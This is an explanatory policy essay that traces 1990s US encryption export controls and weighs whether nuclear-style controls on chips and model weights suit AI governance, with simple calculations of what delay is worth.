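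Published research undermined the system first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. Three researchers at MIT devised a practical version the following year. An employee of the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineers' professional society that publishing such work might violate export law. The researchers published anyway, and a competent programmer anywhere could then learn the method from a library.

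The government tried to keep exported products weak by limiting the length of their keys. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Three years later an American civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that could have tried every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds.

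Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. American companies had to make two versions of each product or sell everyone the weak one. A Washington research group estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The wide range suggests that nobody knew the true figure, but companies were sure enough of the loss to lobby hard against the rules.

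The rules also became difficult to defend in court. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but that a floppy disk holding the same programs needed a licence. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later printed its code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, and other judges had sided with the government, so the courts never settled the question.

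By then the Clinton administration was giving way on encryption exports. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could put their published code online if they notified the government. Sales to a few hostile countries were still banned.

US export controls on encryption gave American codebreakers some help, because most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their software, which was often American and therefore weak. But a foreign government, or a criminal who made some effort, could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s. The controls restricted ordinary users much more than the people Washington was most worried about.

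### Whether nuclear trade is a fair model for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international body like the IAEA to oversee AI. Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, thinks the nuclear model could suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, needs large resources, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he finds genetic engineering a better guide. He advises caution about repeating governments' approach to encryption.

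More broadly, Vermeer finds that controls over physical things have usually mattered more than controls over information. Secrecy and patents can protect information, but they are rarely enough by themselves. The case for the nuclear analogy therefore depends on chips. Inspectors can count them, few factories make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide.

The case against the analogy depends on the fact that a finished model is a file. The parameters of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and no inspector could count the copies afterwards. Knowledge of how to train models spreads too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that leading AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a competitor from overtaking them.

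| | Nuclear material | Encryption in the 1990s | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a second copy | About as much as the first | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| What using it requires | A reactor or a weapon | An ordinary computer | A few servers, or many thousands of chips for heavy use |
| What a supplier can still withhold | Fuel, parts and plants | Very little | Chips, rented computing and newer models |

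AI is like nuclear technology when a country wants to train a leading model or run millions of copies, because both tasks require large amounts of hardware that suppliers can refuse to sell. Chip smuggling weakens this control but doesn't end it.

Controlling small-scale misuse of a published model is much more like controlling encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski report a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public models attacked a simulated company network. A full attempt cost about £65 in computing. No model finished the attack, but in eighteen months the best result rose from almost no progress to more than half of the steps. Limits on chip exports can do little to stop an attacker who needs only £65 of computing.

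Arguments about the analogy between AI and nuclear technology often go wrong because one side is thinking of the data centre and the other of the file containing the model's parameters. A government could reasonably apply nuclear-style controls to chips and large training runs, but it would have to act on a dangerous model before anyone published the parameters. Even with those controls, inspectors could not easily tell peaceful from military use by counting chips.

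### What delay is worth

Controls on physical inputs mostly buy time. Suppose an AI project needs N chips today, an outsider can get only A of them, and better methods halve the number needed every h years. The outsider can then do the same project after a delay of

h × log₂(N/A)

The outsider must wait three years if it has 1,000 chips, the project needs 8,000 and the requirement halves every year. Cutting the outsider's supply to 500 chips adds only one more year. If the requirement halves every six months, the 500-chip limit delays the project by just two years in total. Each time the supply is cut in half, the delay grows only by the time the requirement takes to halve. This calculation applies only if the outsider can't download the finished model.

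Delay has sometimes left time for political change. Argentina and Brazil both learned to enrich uranium in the 1980s, but neither had built a bomb when elected civilian governments replaced their military rulers. In 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Montgomery argues that exposing Khan's network made agreements with Libya and Iran possible partly because Libya had no real programme yet and Iran's was small. The agreement with Iran restrained its programme for only a few years.

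With software, delay is mainly useful for repairing weaknesses before attackers can find them. Suppose a model that is good at hacking would cause $500 million of damage if everyone could download it today, and waiting five months would cost honest users $150 million in lost benefits. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, 59 percent will be left after five months, and the damage will fall by about $205 million, which is more than the delay costs. If they fix only 5 percent a month, the damage will fall by about $113 million, which is less than the delay costs. The delay breaks even when they fix about 7 percent a month.

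Slow repair may well be the weak point. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also note that the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Organisations could fix many of these without access to the best models, but many left them unfixed for years before AI made the attacks easier.

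Delaying the spread of a technology harms honest users even if nobody makes good use of the extra time. To prepare for the day when strong encryption was everywhere, the US government spent much of the 1990s trying to persuade companies to build encryption that kept a spare key for the police. The plan failed almost completely because customers didn't want the products and experts doubted they could be secure. Meanwhile, programmers had built the weak keys allowed for export into software around the world. In 2015, fifteen years after the export limits ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using these keys.
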